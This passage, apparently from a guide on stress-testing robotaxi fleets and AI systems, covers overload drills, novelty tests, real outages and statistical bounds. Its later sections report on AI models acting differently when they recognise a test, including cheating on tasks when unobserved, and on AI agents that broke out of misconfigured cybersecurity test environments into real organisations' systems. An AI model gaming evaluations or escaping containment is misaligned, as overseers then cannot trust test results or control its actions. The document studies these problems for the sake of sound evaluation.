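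An urgent request can be hard to recognise. A car at a dark signal may send a routine request without detecting the ambulance behind it. The ambulance crew can report the problem, but its call goes to the hotline, which may be answered at another desk. Waymo told the city hearing that the surge in assistance requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. The team should have an actor phone the hotline about a specific car and measure how long the call takes to move that car's request to the front of the queue.

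Some actors should exaggerate. If every caller says that the matter is urgent, the priority queue soon becomes an ordinary one.

#### Measuring delay and error

The team measures delay by recording the median wait, the longest wait and the number of cars standing still. It should time each stop from when the car stops until it moves again, because the car stays stopped if it rejects an answer or never receives it. The team measures error by recording wrong approvals, wrong refusals and unanswered requests separately. Workload questionnaires are useful after each step, but agents shouldn't fill them in during a surge.

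To measure wrong approvals, the team has to plant requests that agents should refuse, such as one from a car beside a school bus with its stop arms out. If an agent wrongly approves 5% of them, the team needs 59 planted requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. But planting them too often would make agents unusually careful. If only one request in 50 is planted, agents have to handle 2,950 requests to reach 59 planted ones. At 30 seconds each, that takes almost 25 hours, or about two and a half hours if all ten agents share the requests. Showing that the rate stays below the 2% limit would take longer.

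The agents should agree in advance to take part in such tests, but they shouldn't know the date. If they expect a surge at 5 pm on Thursday, they will postpone their breaks, put their phones away and look carefully for school buses.

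## Testing unexpected situations, from simulation to live drills

Remote agents can't prepare for an overload test if they don't know its date, but the engineers who wrote the test still know which stressor it will use. In a city, the system will eventually face a situation that nobody at the company thought of. The company can test for that only if outsiders choose the situation and keep it secret from everyone at the company.

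### One changed rule

In this invented test, a robotaxi company lets an outside team alter its simulated city. The company's engineers know that something will change during the month, but not what or when. On the twelfth day, the outside team reverses Station Road, a one-way street, and puts up signs showing the new direction. The cars' map still shows the old one.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
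| 9:00 | Station Road changes direction |
| 9:40 | The first car reaches it and drives in against the traffic |
| 10:05 | After six cars have made this mistake, the software reports that the street no longer matches the map |
| 10:30 | The last car has a correct route |

Detection took 25 minutes from the first encounter, or 65 minutes from the change. Testers should record both, since a car can't detect a change in a street it hasn't visited. They should also look at what the six cars did before detection. A car that slowed to walking pace and pulled over did much better than one that carried on at 40 km/h, although neither reported a change. Recovery took another 25 minutes.

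The team also needs months in which nothing changes, to measure how often the software raises false alarms. Software that raises an alarm every other day would probably raise one soon after the direction of Station Road changed, even if it hadn't detected the change.

### DARPA's surprises in Monopoly

DARPA, a research agency of the US military, set up a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) to study such surprises. Some teams wrote the surprises and others built AI agents to cope with them, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). The programme sorted surprises into eight levels by which part of the world changes. The table applies the levels to a robotaxi, with invented examples.

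| Level | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Object | A street-cleaning machine trails a long hose |
| Agent | A police robot directs the traffic |
| Action | Cyclists adopt a new hand signal |
| Relation | Workers put the cones behind a hole instead of in front of it |
| Interaction | Two delivery robots block each other and the road |
| Rule | A one-way street changes direction |
| Goal | People order cars to sit in the cool air during a heatwave |
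| Event | A water main bursts |

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a Monopoly simulator that several SAIL-ON teams used. Agents had to react during play without stopping to retrain.

Some changes look dramatic but make no difference. In American Monopoly, Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two blue properties, and a player must own both before building on either. If the evaluators paint only Boardwalk lime-green, a colour no other property has, its owner can build at once, but if they paint both lime-green, the game plays as it did before. To screen out empty changes, *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) rated each change by how much it altered a baseline agent's results over thousands of games. Similarly, a robotaxi team could try its surprises on an old version of the software, without showing them to the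 current developers.

In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) report that outside evaluators tested the team's agent on more than 60 changes to Monopoly, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each. Each tournament began with the ordinary game, and at some point the evaluators changed one thing. They did not know how the agent worked, so they couldn't favour or avoid its weak points, even unintentionally.

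The agent compared the board with the one it expected and treated any mismatch as a change. It noticed every change in eight of nine categories and raised no false alarms. In the ninth, hard changes to relations, it missed 20%. One of these changes affected only a player who owned all the green properties, which are expensive, so an agent that never completed the set never encountered the new rule.

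A robotaxi can also miss a change because it never drives past it. If it uses Station Road on 2% of its trips, the chance that it avoids the road for 50 trips is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Testers should send some cars there on purpose, and report changes the cars never encountered separately from those they encountered but missed.

Thai and colleagues conclude that their agent could handle such changes perfectly, but its win rate fell after the change in five of the nine categories. For medium changes to relations, for example, it fell from 86% to 79%, which was still better than the comparison agent's 65%.

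Noticing a change and coping with it are different abilities. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier agent that won 76% of its games before any change. It noticed 32% of the hard changes to the board's layout and colours, yet won 82% of its games after them. When hard changes introduced new kinds of objects or actions, it noticed 48% of them but won 29% of its games, while a competing team's agent won 43%.

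Mismatches are also much easier to interpret in Monopoly than in traffic. The agent has a complete rule book, so a mismatch nearly always means that something has changed. When a robotaxi's camera picture doesn't match its map, the cause may just be a shadow or a parked van.

Each surprise can be used only once. After the engineers have fixed the system's response to Station Road, that case belongs in the ordinary scenario library, and the outside team needs a new surprise. If the team has 24 surprises and uses four for each software release, it will run out after six releases.

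### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers vehicles that cause harm even though nothing in them has broken. Its scope includes remote assistance that can lead to hazards but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, so a company needs other methods for most of the manipulation tests.

Under the standard, this kind of weakness is a functional insufficiency. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes incomplete requirements, such as the lack of any requirement about fire hoses, from technical limits, such as a camera that can't pick out a wet hose in the dark. The triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour, such as a hose across an unlit street.

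Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone on the team knows about them. They test the known hazardous ones directly. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) explains that they also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, which become known once found. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the number of scenarios in a group does not measure its risk. For example, a hundred unknown scenarios in which a vehicle scrapes a kerb may matter less than one in which it blocks a hospital entrance.

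Developers have to argue statistically that the remaining risk from hazards nobody has found is small enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods for this in the SOTIF standard. A simple argument uses driving time. If dangerous surprises occur at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of meeting none in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*), which falls to 5% when *rt* is about 3. To claim with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in 100,000 hours, a company must drive about 300,000 hours without one.

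A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, can log 300,000 hours in 25 days, but the weather may stay dry and the power on throughout. The formula treats those hours as independent, even though cars driving on the same afternoon share the same weather. A month without incidents is therefore decent evidence about hazards that strike single cars but very weak evidence about those that strike the whole fleet.

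A hazard unknown to the company can be routine for other people. Missy Cummings, the former federal safety adviser, rejected the idea that the San Francisco blackout was an edge case, because California loses power all the time (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)). The people who write surprise scenarios for tests should therefore include firefighters, tow-truck drivers and bus controllers.

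### The Bay Area floods

Flooding, already a known hazard, halted Waymo's Bay Area service on 18 November 2026. Campbell writes that Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo updated the software, but later had to pause its Atlanta service when another car drove into a flooded road there.

In November, a storm flooded San Francisco and stranded Waymo robotaxis, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). A spokesperson said Waymo had watched the storm for hours and reduced its fleet beforehand. The company suspended the service at about 11 am. The mayor counted at least five cars stuck in flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before the company's operators got her car into the right-hand lane.

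In Texas, Waymo cars had driven into floodwater, but CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes a different failure in San Francisco, where cars blocked traffic at flooded places. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) infers that Waymo now makes its cars stop when in doubt. If so, a test that recorded only whether cars entered deep water would show an improvement and miss the blocked junctions.

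Testers should also examine when managers decide to suspend service. Waymo paused its San Francisco service for a flash-flood warning in December 2025 (KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). On 23 November 2026, it stopped service at 4 am, ahead of the next storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A test could give managers a series of worsening forecasts and have them decide after each one whether to continue. Some of the forecast storms should not arrive, because otherwise a company could score well by stopping for every forecast, even though doing so would strand customers unnecessarily.

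### The mass stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, a large city in central China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

During the Wuhan outage, one passenger read on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came (Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. One passenger said the system repeatedly cut off his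 emergency calls and customer service answered only after he had dialled more than 20 times (凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)). Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars that other drivers had hit from behind.

The police blamed a "system failure" without explaining it. 凤凰网's column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives the unofficial explanation that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal-risk strategy of stopping where they were. If that is right, each car did what its designers intended, and the result was a common-cause failure. The designers may have pictured a single car on an ordinary street, where help could plausibly arrive in five minutes.

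Bloomberg News reported in April that China had stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles (Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026)). Apollo Go was reportedly back in three Wuhan districts by 3 August, about four months after the stop.

### One lost connection, four kinds of test

A company could test for a lost connection at four levels of realism. In simulation, it can cut the connection at a thousand moments and count how many cars stop on bridges, in tunnels or in a middle lane. This mainly takes computer time and the work of building the model. The results can mislead if the simulated city is easier to handle than the real one. For example, if simulated passengers walk away as soon as the doors open, the team will never see what happens when people sit for two hours in a car they are afraid to leave.

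In a tabletop exercise, people from the company and the city talk through the same event. An exercise with twelve people that lasts three hours takes 36 working hours. Participants may discover that nobody knows who can order the cars off the ring road. However, talking about a call to the hotline doesn't show how long it would take to get help. In June 2025, six months before the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without an effective response, according to SFMTA. Participants should therefore dial the number during the exercise. SFMTA also notes that organisers frequently base tabletop exercises on past events, so the group may not practise for anything new. An outsider can prevent that by writing the scenario and keeping it sealed until the exercise starts.

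At the third level, called chaos engineering, engineers deliberately cause faults in a running service while they watch and can undo them. Netflix popularized the practice with a program that shut down its own servers at random, and Google's disaster-recovery tests involve staff as well as computers. A robotaxi team would first write down what should stay normal, for example that every car reaches a safe stopping place within two minutes. It would then disconnect one parked car from the cloud, and later five cars with safety drivers on quiet roads, and compare them with cars that are still connected. The team might find that the emergency button also needs the cloud, which nobody had noticed on the diagrams.

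These tests take up safety drivers' time and inconvenience some customers, and a fault may spread further than planned. A test with a small fault can also miss a threshold. If the company's staff can rescue 30 cars in an hour, tests with five, ten and twenty cars will all pass, and the team won't learn what happens with 100.

A live drill adds streets, vehicles and emergency crews, so it can show whether a firefighter in gloves can open the car door. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief near Phoenix, wants one standard procedure for all robotaxis because crews have no time to look up which company's vehicle they are facing (Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*). A four-hour drill with sixty people takes 240 working hours, nearly seven times as many as the tabletop exercise, and someone could get hurt. People also tend to behave well when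 they know it is a drill. It makes sense to fix the problems found in less demanding tests before closing any streets.

### ARIA: three levels for AI applications

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a similar combination on AI applications in a pilot called ARIA. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model tests confirm claimed abilities, red teams try to make the application break its rules, and field tests study how people use it in ordinary life. Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025).

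The applications had to plan meals, plan trips, or discuss television series without spoiling the plot. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. The meal planner's model test used eight fixed requests, including one for barbecue recipes that accounted for a nut allergy. Ordinary testers chose their own meals and restrictions.

The table gives example scores from NIST (2025) for one application on each task. The scale runs to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

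| Task | Model test | Red team | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The television application scored worst with ordinary users, though a company might have expected them to be the easiest test. The meal planner scored worst on the fixed requests. NIST warns against comparing the rows because the applications and tasks differ. In each example, the overall score equals the highest (worst) of the three, so a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another.

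Users' impressions alone would not have been enough. Annotators who read the meal planner's field-test conversations scored them at 3.56, while the testers' questionnaires came to 2.03. A person who gets a friendly, well-written recipe may not notice a forbidden ingredient in it. The annotators could not always tell whether an application had broken a rule, either. They answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

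NIST is still working out how to express the uncertainty of these scores, so a small gap, such as the one between 3.39 and 2.80, may mean little. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for others who want to run such evaluations.

### What officials have asked for

In February 2026, San Francisco asked the state's regulators to make emergency planning compulsory for robotaxi companies. SFMTA filed five requests. Companies should have to:

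- write an emergency plan suited to the size of their fleet and based on how it has performed in emergencies
- consult the affected public agencies about the draft
- tell local authorities, on request, how many stops occurred, where, and for how long
- test the plan with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, where an agency asks for it, on the road
- update the plan as the fleet or service area grows

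The city wants an obligation because, in its experience, companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit. Its third request matters for the others because a city can't judge whether a plan would have worked without the times and places of past stops.

Texas has since moved towards meeting the first request. Its new rules will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A written plan is a useful first step, but a company can file one without its night-shift staff having read it.

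In November 2026, California temporarily banned Waymo's cars from freeways after three entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were setting up a blockade (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). Waymo said these incidents caused no injuries or collisions. TuttoTech also mentions fines from 2028 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles. Such penalties give companies a reason to rehearse these situations but don't specify how to do it.

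In July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, head of the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*). He told them to work on the problem immediately and said the agency would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) quotes him as calling the problem a "functional insufficiency", the term used in ISO 21448, and as denying that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. Axios adds that it is unclear how the agency would punish companies.

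According to the column on Wuhan, China's draft compulsory safety standard requires a vehicle to manage on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Cutting the connection during a test would check this directly.

### A half-day drill

Philip Koopman suggested after the blackout that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. The draft drill below, with assumed details, is for a city and a company with 300 robotaxis. It takes place on six closed blocks on a Sunday morning. Twenty cars drive there with safety drivers, and a simulator adds requests from the other 280 so the remote agents face the load of a whole fleet. Another team handles the real service.

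Everyone knows the date of the live drill because closing six blocks can't be kept secret, but only the director, the person who writes the surprises and the safety officer know what will happen.

| Role | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Director | City emergency manager | Starts and ends the drill |
| Surprise writer | Fire officer from another city | Chooses the surprises and releases them on time |
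| Safety officer | Someone with no stake in the result | Checks the surprises beforehand and can stop everything |
| Fleet team | Duty manager, ten remote agents, hotline clerk, recovery drivers | Run the service as usual |
| City team | Dispatchers, one ambulance crew, one fire crew | Respond as usual |
| Actors | Volunteers | Play passengers and bystanders from written cards |
| Timekeepers | Observers with matching clocks | Record what happens and help nobody |

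Both sides agree on three limits beforehand. No car may hold up the ambulance for more than 60 seconds, the hotline must answer within 30 seconds, and all cars must be out of the way within 30 minutes of an order to suspend the service.

| Time | What happens | What the timekeepers record |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Briefing, radio check and a trial of the stop signal | Whether every car stops |
| 8:30 | Normal service | Ordinary waits, for comparison |
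| 8:50 | The traffic lights go dark | Requests per minute and time per answer |
| 9:05 | Half the cars lose their connection | Where each one stops |
| 9:15 | A car blocks the ambulance, and a dispatcher calls the hotline | Time until someone answers and until the car moves |
| 9:30 | A passenger in a stopped car does not respond | Whether anyone checks her breathing, and how the crew gets in |
| 9:45 | The duty manager leaves without a word | Time until someone else takes over |
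| 10:00 | Police reverse a one-way street to let people out | Time to detection and wrong-way entries before it |
| 10:20 | The connection returns, and every car asks for help | Longest wait and wrong answers |
| 10:40 | The director orders a suspension if nobody has done so | Time until the last car is clear |
| 11:15 | Debriefing | Each group's own account, written before the discussion |
| 12:00 | End | |

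Austin's emergency services received 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of such calls ended with a trip to hospital, according to the article that quotes Dwiggins. During a blackout, a dispatcher would have to decide whether to send an ambulance to an unresponsive passenger.

The stopping rules should be short enough to remember:

- The safety officer ends the drill if anyone is hurt, if a car leaves the closed blocks or if a drill message reaches a live emergency line.
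- The safety officer pauses it if a crew gets a real call, if radio contact fails or if an outsider comes within two metres of a moving car.
- Anyone can pause it by saying "real emergency", and nobody has to justify doing so.

A drill should not be stopped just because the result is bad. If the ambulance has to wait ten minutes, the timekeepers should let it wait, because an observer who moved the car to help would keep the drill from recording the full delay.

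### Keeping the test contained

Tests can affect systems outside the test environment. In 2026, AI agents in several cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of real organisations. In some of these cases, the testers had misconfigured the environment that was meant to contain the agents.

The barrier that isolates a test also needs to be tested. Before the real run, the team can try a few harmless actions that the barrier should block, such as sending a message to an outside address the team owns. If the message arrives, the run has to wait. The agent should have only fake passwords and no internet access. The logs and the off switch should be on separate equipment that the agent can't reach. Someone should watch the run, and the team should have a list of who to warn if something gets out.

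Even on closed streets, a drill can affect people outside it through witnesses and stray messages. Passers-by who see twenty stopped cars may call the emergency number, so the dispatchers on regular duty need to know about the drill, even though the dispatchers taking part aren't told what surprises are planned. Every drill message should begin with the word "exercise", and drill calls should go to a separate number. The false road closures should appear only on a copy of the map.

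Afterwards, someone has to check the real maps as well, because a closure left over from Sunday could divert buses on Monday.

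## Judging what the results show

Suppose one car in the half-day drill delayed the ambulance by 75 seconds and the other nineteen caused no trouble. The company and the city had agreed on a limit of 60 seconds, so the drill failed on that point. They can spend the debriefing on how to fix the problem, rather than on whether the other cars' performance makes up for the delay to the patient.

An acceptance limit specifies what testers measure, the worst value they will accept and how many runs must meet it. Testers should base the limit on the harm, such as how long a patient can wait, rather than on the system's performance last year. They should also write the rule for discarding runs in advance. Otherwise they may discard a failed run because a dog was near the car, without checking for dogs in the runs that passed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends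 that AI companies register their decision criteria before deciding on a release, so that nobody can reinterpret the results afterwards.

### Four measurements

The table shows how two fleets of 300 robotaxis cope with a simulated blackout. The limit is ten cars blocking a lane at once. All figures are assumed.

| Junctions without power | Cars blocking a lane, fleet A | Cars blocking a lane, fleet B |
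|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 |
| 30% | 9 | 2 |
| 40% | 13 | 140 |
| 50% | 17 | 260 |

Both fleets have a failure threshold of 40%, to the nearest step, and fleet B does better at every step below it. Fleet A has the better slope of degradation (how much worse the result gets with each step). It blocks about four more lanes with each step, so its managers would notice the trouble growing and could call cars back. Fleet B gives almost no warning, and its testers should add smaller steps between 30% and 40%.

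The team should also count the people affected, including those outside the cars. If each blocked lane delays 20 people, fleet A delays 260 people at the 40% step and fleet B delays 2,800. The report should separately list anyone for whom a delay is dangerous, such as a patient in an ambulance. The team also measures recovery time from when power returns until the last lane is clear. Recovery might take 15 minutes for fleet A and three hours for fleet B.

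An average can hide a rare failure that affects a whole city. Suppose one company strands a single car every day, while another strands none on 364 days of the year and all 300 of its cars on the remaining day. The second company has the better average, 0.8 cars a day compared with 1. But if tow trucks can remove ten cars an hour, clearing all 300 takes 30 hours.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to evaluate robots, recommends reporting the worst outcome and the severity of violations as well as averages. It also separates completing a task from completing it safely. A robotaxi that gets through a fire scene by driving over a hose is an "unsafe success", which would still raise a simple completion rate. A car that gives up and stops may be a "safe failure", but only if nobody behind it urgently needs to pass.

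### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose a team does 300 independent runs and none fails. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

If the system failed in more than 1% of runs, it would complete 299 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. A team that sees 299 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. For other large numbers of clean runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the upper bound. If one run fails, the team needs 473 runs in total to keep the bound at 1%.

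Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. Kaur calculates that if harm occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 520 attempts still has a 59% chance of finding none. Direct testing is barely practical for road deaths. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives human drivers a rate of about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. To claim with 95% confidence that its cars match that rate, a company would have to drive them about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would need about ten years.

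### When the trials are not independent

Now suppose the 300 runs come from ten simulated blackouts with 30 cars in each. The within-group correlation measures how closely the results of cars in the same blackout are linked. At 0, one car's failure doesn't make the others more or less likely to fail, and at 1, the cars all pass or all fail. When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.5 means that if one car fails, each other car in that blackout has about an even chance of failing too.

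The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect, which is 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation. Here the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 300 runs provide as much information as about 19 independent runs. Putting 19 into the formula for the upper bound gives about 15%.

Kaur warns that this last step is a rough shortcut, because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. A beta-binomial model, which gives each blackout its own failure rate, accounts for the correlation directly. In this example it lowers the bound to about 7%, though that figure depends on the assumed variation in failure rates between blackouts.

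| How the team counts 300 clean runs | Number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every car is independent | 300 | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.5, beta-binomial model | 10 groups of 30 | 7% |
| Correlation of 0.5, short cut | 19 | 15% |
| Each blackout is one trial | 10 | 26% |

The first three bounds are for the chance that a given car fails, and the 26% is for the chance that a blackout causes at least one failure. These runs had no failures, so the team can't use them to estimate the correlation between failures. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), it is therefore safer to treat the number of groups as the sample size. At a correlation of 1, each group counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains.

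A team also can't use one corrected sample size for every statistic. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. Testers who report both the typical blockage and the longest ones need a separate correction for each.

Cars in the same blackout can all fail from a common cause because they share software, unlit traffic signals and a pool of remote agents. Running 300 cars through one blackout therefore counts as one trial of how the fleet copes with blackouts, even if it reveals a lot about individual cars.

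Even successive runs of one car can depend on each other. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons. A system may stay for a while in the conditions that make it fail, its first failure may corrupt its internal state, or its surroundings may become steadily more stressful. In the San Francisco blackout, for example, Waymo's good record at 3 pm was weak evidence of how its cars would perform at 5 pm.

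Salako and Zhao also find cases where a record with no failures gives less confidence than one with some. This can happen when each run tends to repeat the result of the one before, because even an unreliable system can then go a long time without failing. A few isolated failures among many successes are evidence against such a pattern.

Red teams face the same problem. The repeated-attempts calculation shows what an attacker may achieve, but 200 failed attempts by one person who learns from each are not 200 independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. For a second, the company has to start again with a different attacker who knows nothing about the first one's attempts.

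### People who behave differently in a test

Even a team with enough independent trials can get the wrong answer if the people in them are unrealistic. The team can check simulated people as in the stadium car park example, by predicting how the crowd behaves at a match that it did not use to calibrate the crowd model. It should decide beforehand how large a gap between the predicted and actual behaviour it will accept.

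Cui, Fang and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for traffic in *VP-AutoTest*. They drove five kinds of scenario on real roads, with people driving the surrounding cars, and repeated them on a test platform that mixes real and simulated vehicles. The movements matched closely, with correlations of 0.985 to 0.993, but the platform's traffic swayed more. Correlation can also be high when the errors are large. If real delays are 20, 40 and 60 seconds and the simulation predicts 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is half the true value. Cui and colleagues also measured the size of the errors, which is more useful for judging a limit set in seconds.

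In a separate trial of cars that coordinate at a junction, one real car braked more gently than its simulated version. This caused another car to make an emergency stop in the middle of the junction, which the simulation had not predicted. A simulation can match a trial well overall and still miss the most important event.

Volunteers who know they are in a test may be unusually patient, or may overact because they think the testers want trouble. Testers can partly check for this by hiding the stressor from the volunteers and comparing their behaviour with film of people in the same place on an ordinary day. If volunteers step aside in three seconds and ordinary pedestrians take ten, the blockage times from the test are probably too short.

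The nearest evidence concerns safety drivers, who take over if a car gets into trouble. Cui and colleagues cite figures in which drivers started 77% of takeovers on their own initiative, without a system failure. This shows that the person supervising a test can change its result, but not that the takeovers were unnecessary, since some may have prevented a crash. Cui and colleagues therefore continue the run in simulation after a takeover, to see what the software would have done. In one example, the simulated car completed a left turn safely without the driver's help.

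### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model has evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is in a test. It may behave better there than in real use, but it may also behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026. They tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

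The models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting planted instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The match between test and real cases was approximate, but the study is a good reason not to correct for awareness by subtracting a few points from every score.

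A more direct check is to run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempts models to cheat and adding one line that identified it as part of a benchmark. With that line, the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test without the added line, so 34% isn't necessarily its rate in real use.

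Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A tester who counted only unprompted remarks would conclude that awareness had fallen.

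Methods for reading a model's internal activity are not yet a reliable substitute. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined. That doesn't show whether a model recognised a particular test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning that in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods on the activity that preceded the sign, and none could reliably predict which answers would contain it.

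How much awareness of being tested changes behaviour is still in dispute. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic dampened the internal signs of test recognition in Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some misbehaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions. Donnelly and colleagues cite work on openly available models in which adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's report on its later model Mythos 5.2 barely addresses the question. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model found that recognising a test had shaped a choice, but the report includes little about whether the choices became better or worse.

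Anthropic accepts that its models may notice tests more often than researchers can detect, and intends to maintain other sources of evidence (Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A company that has deployed an AI agent could do the same by comparing test results with records of real use.

### Software that has changed since the test

A result applies to the version that testers examined. Evaluators can check whether it still applies by comparing every version number in the test record with the system in service, then repeating the tests that a change could affect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes that call for a review, including new firmware, recalibrated sensors, a different cloud service, new users and new rules about who may authorise what. It doesn't require a complete retest after every change, which would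 be unaffordable for a company that updates its software every few weeks.

The two Fable models show how much one update can matter. A tester who found that the benchmark line hardly affected version 5.1 would have been wrong to assume the same of 5.2. Adding up clean runs from different versions is a similar mistake. If a company did 100 clean runs on each of three versions, the bound for the current version is 3%, unless the company can show that the changes between versions don't matter.

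### Can the tests estimate risk?

Some researchers use test results to estimate how often a system will fail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this for autonomous vehicles by combining road miles with the confidence an assessor had before the road test. The method assumes the least favourable prior belief consistent with that confidence.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, from design reviews and simulation, that a car fails in at most one run in 1,000. The required limit is one in 100. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 1,000 and a 10% chance that it is just over one in 100. After *n* clean independent runs, the confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

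0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ).

The figure is 99.3% for 300 runs but 91% for ten, hardly more than the assessor started with. If the 300 cars went through only ten blackouts, 91% may be closer to the truth.

The failure rate in a stress test depends on the conditions that testers choose, as it did in the aircraft search. When Cui and colleagues let surrounding cars adapt their behaviour to challenge the car under test, the share of dangerous moments rose from 2.64% to 5.80%. The car under test was the same in both cases, and neither figure is its rate on ordinary roads. Kaur adds that a test with no failures places no limit on failures outside the test unless some assumption links the test cases to real use.

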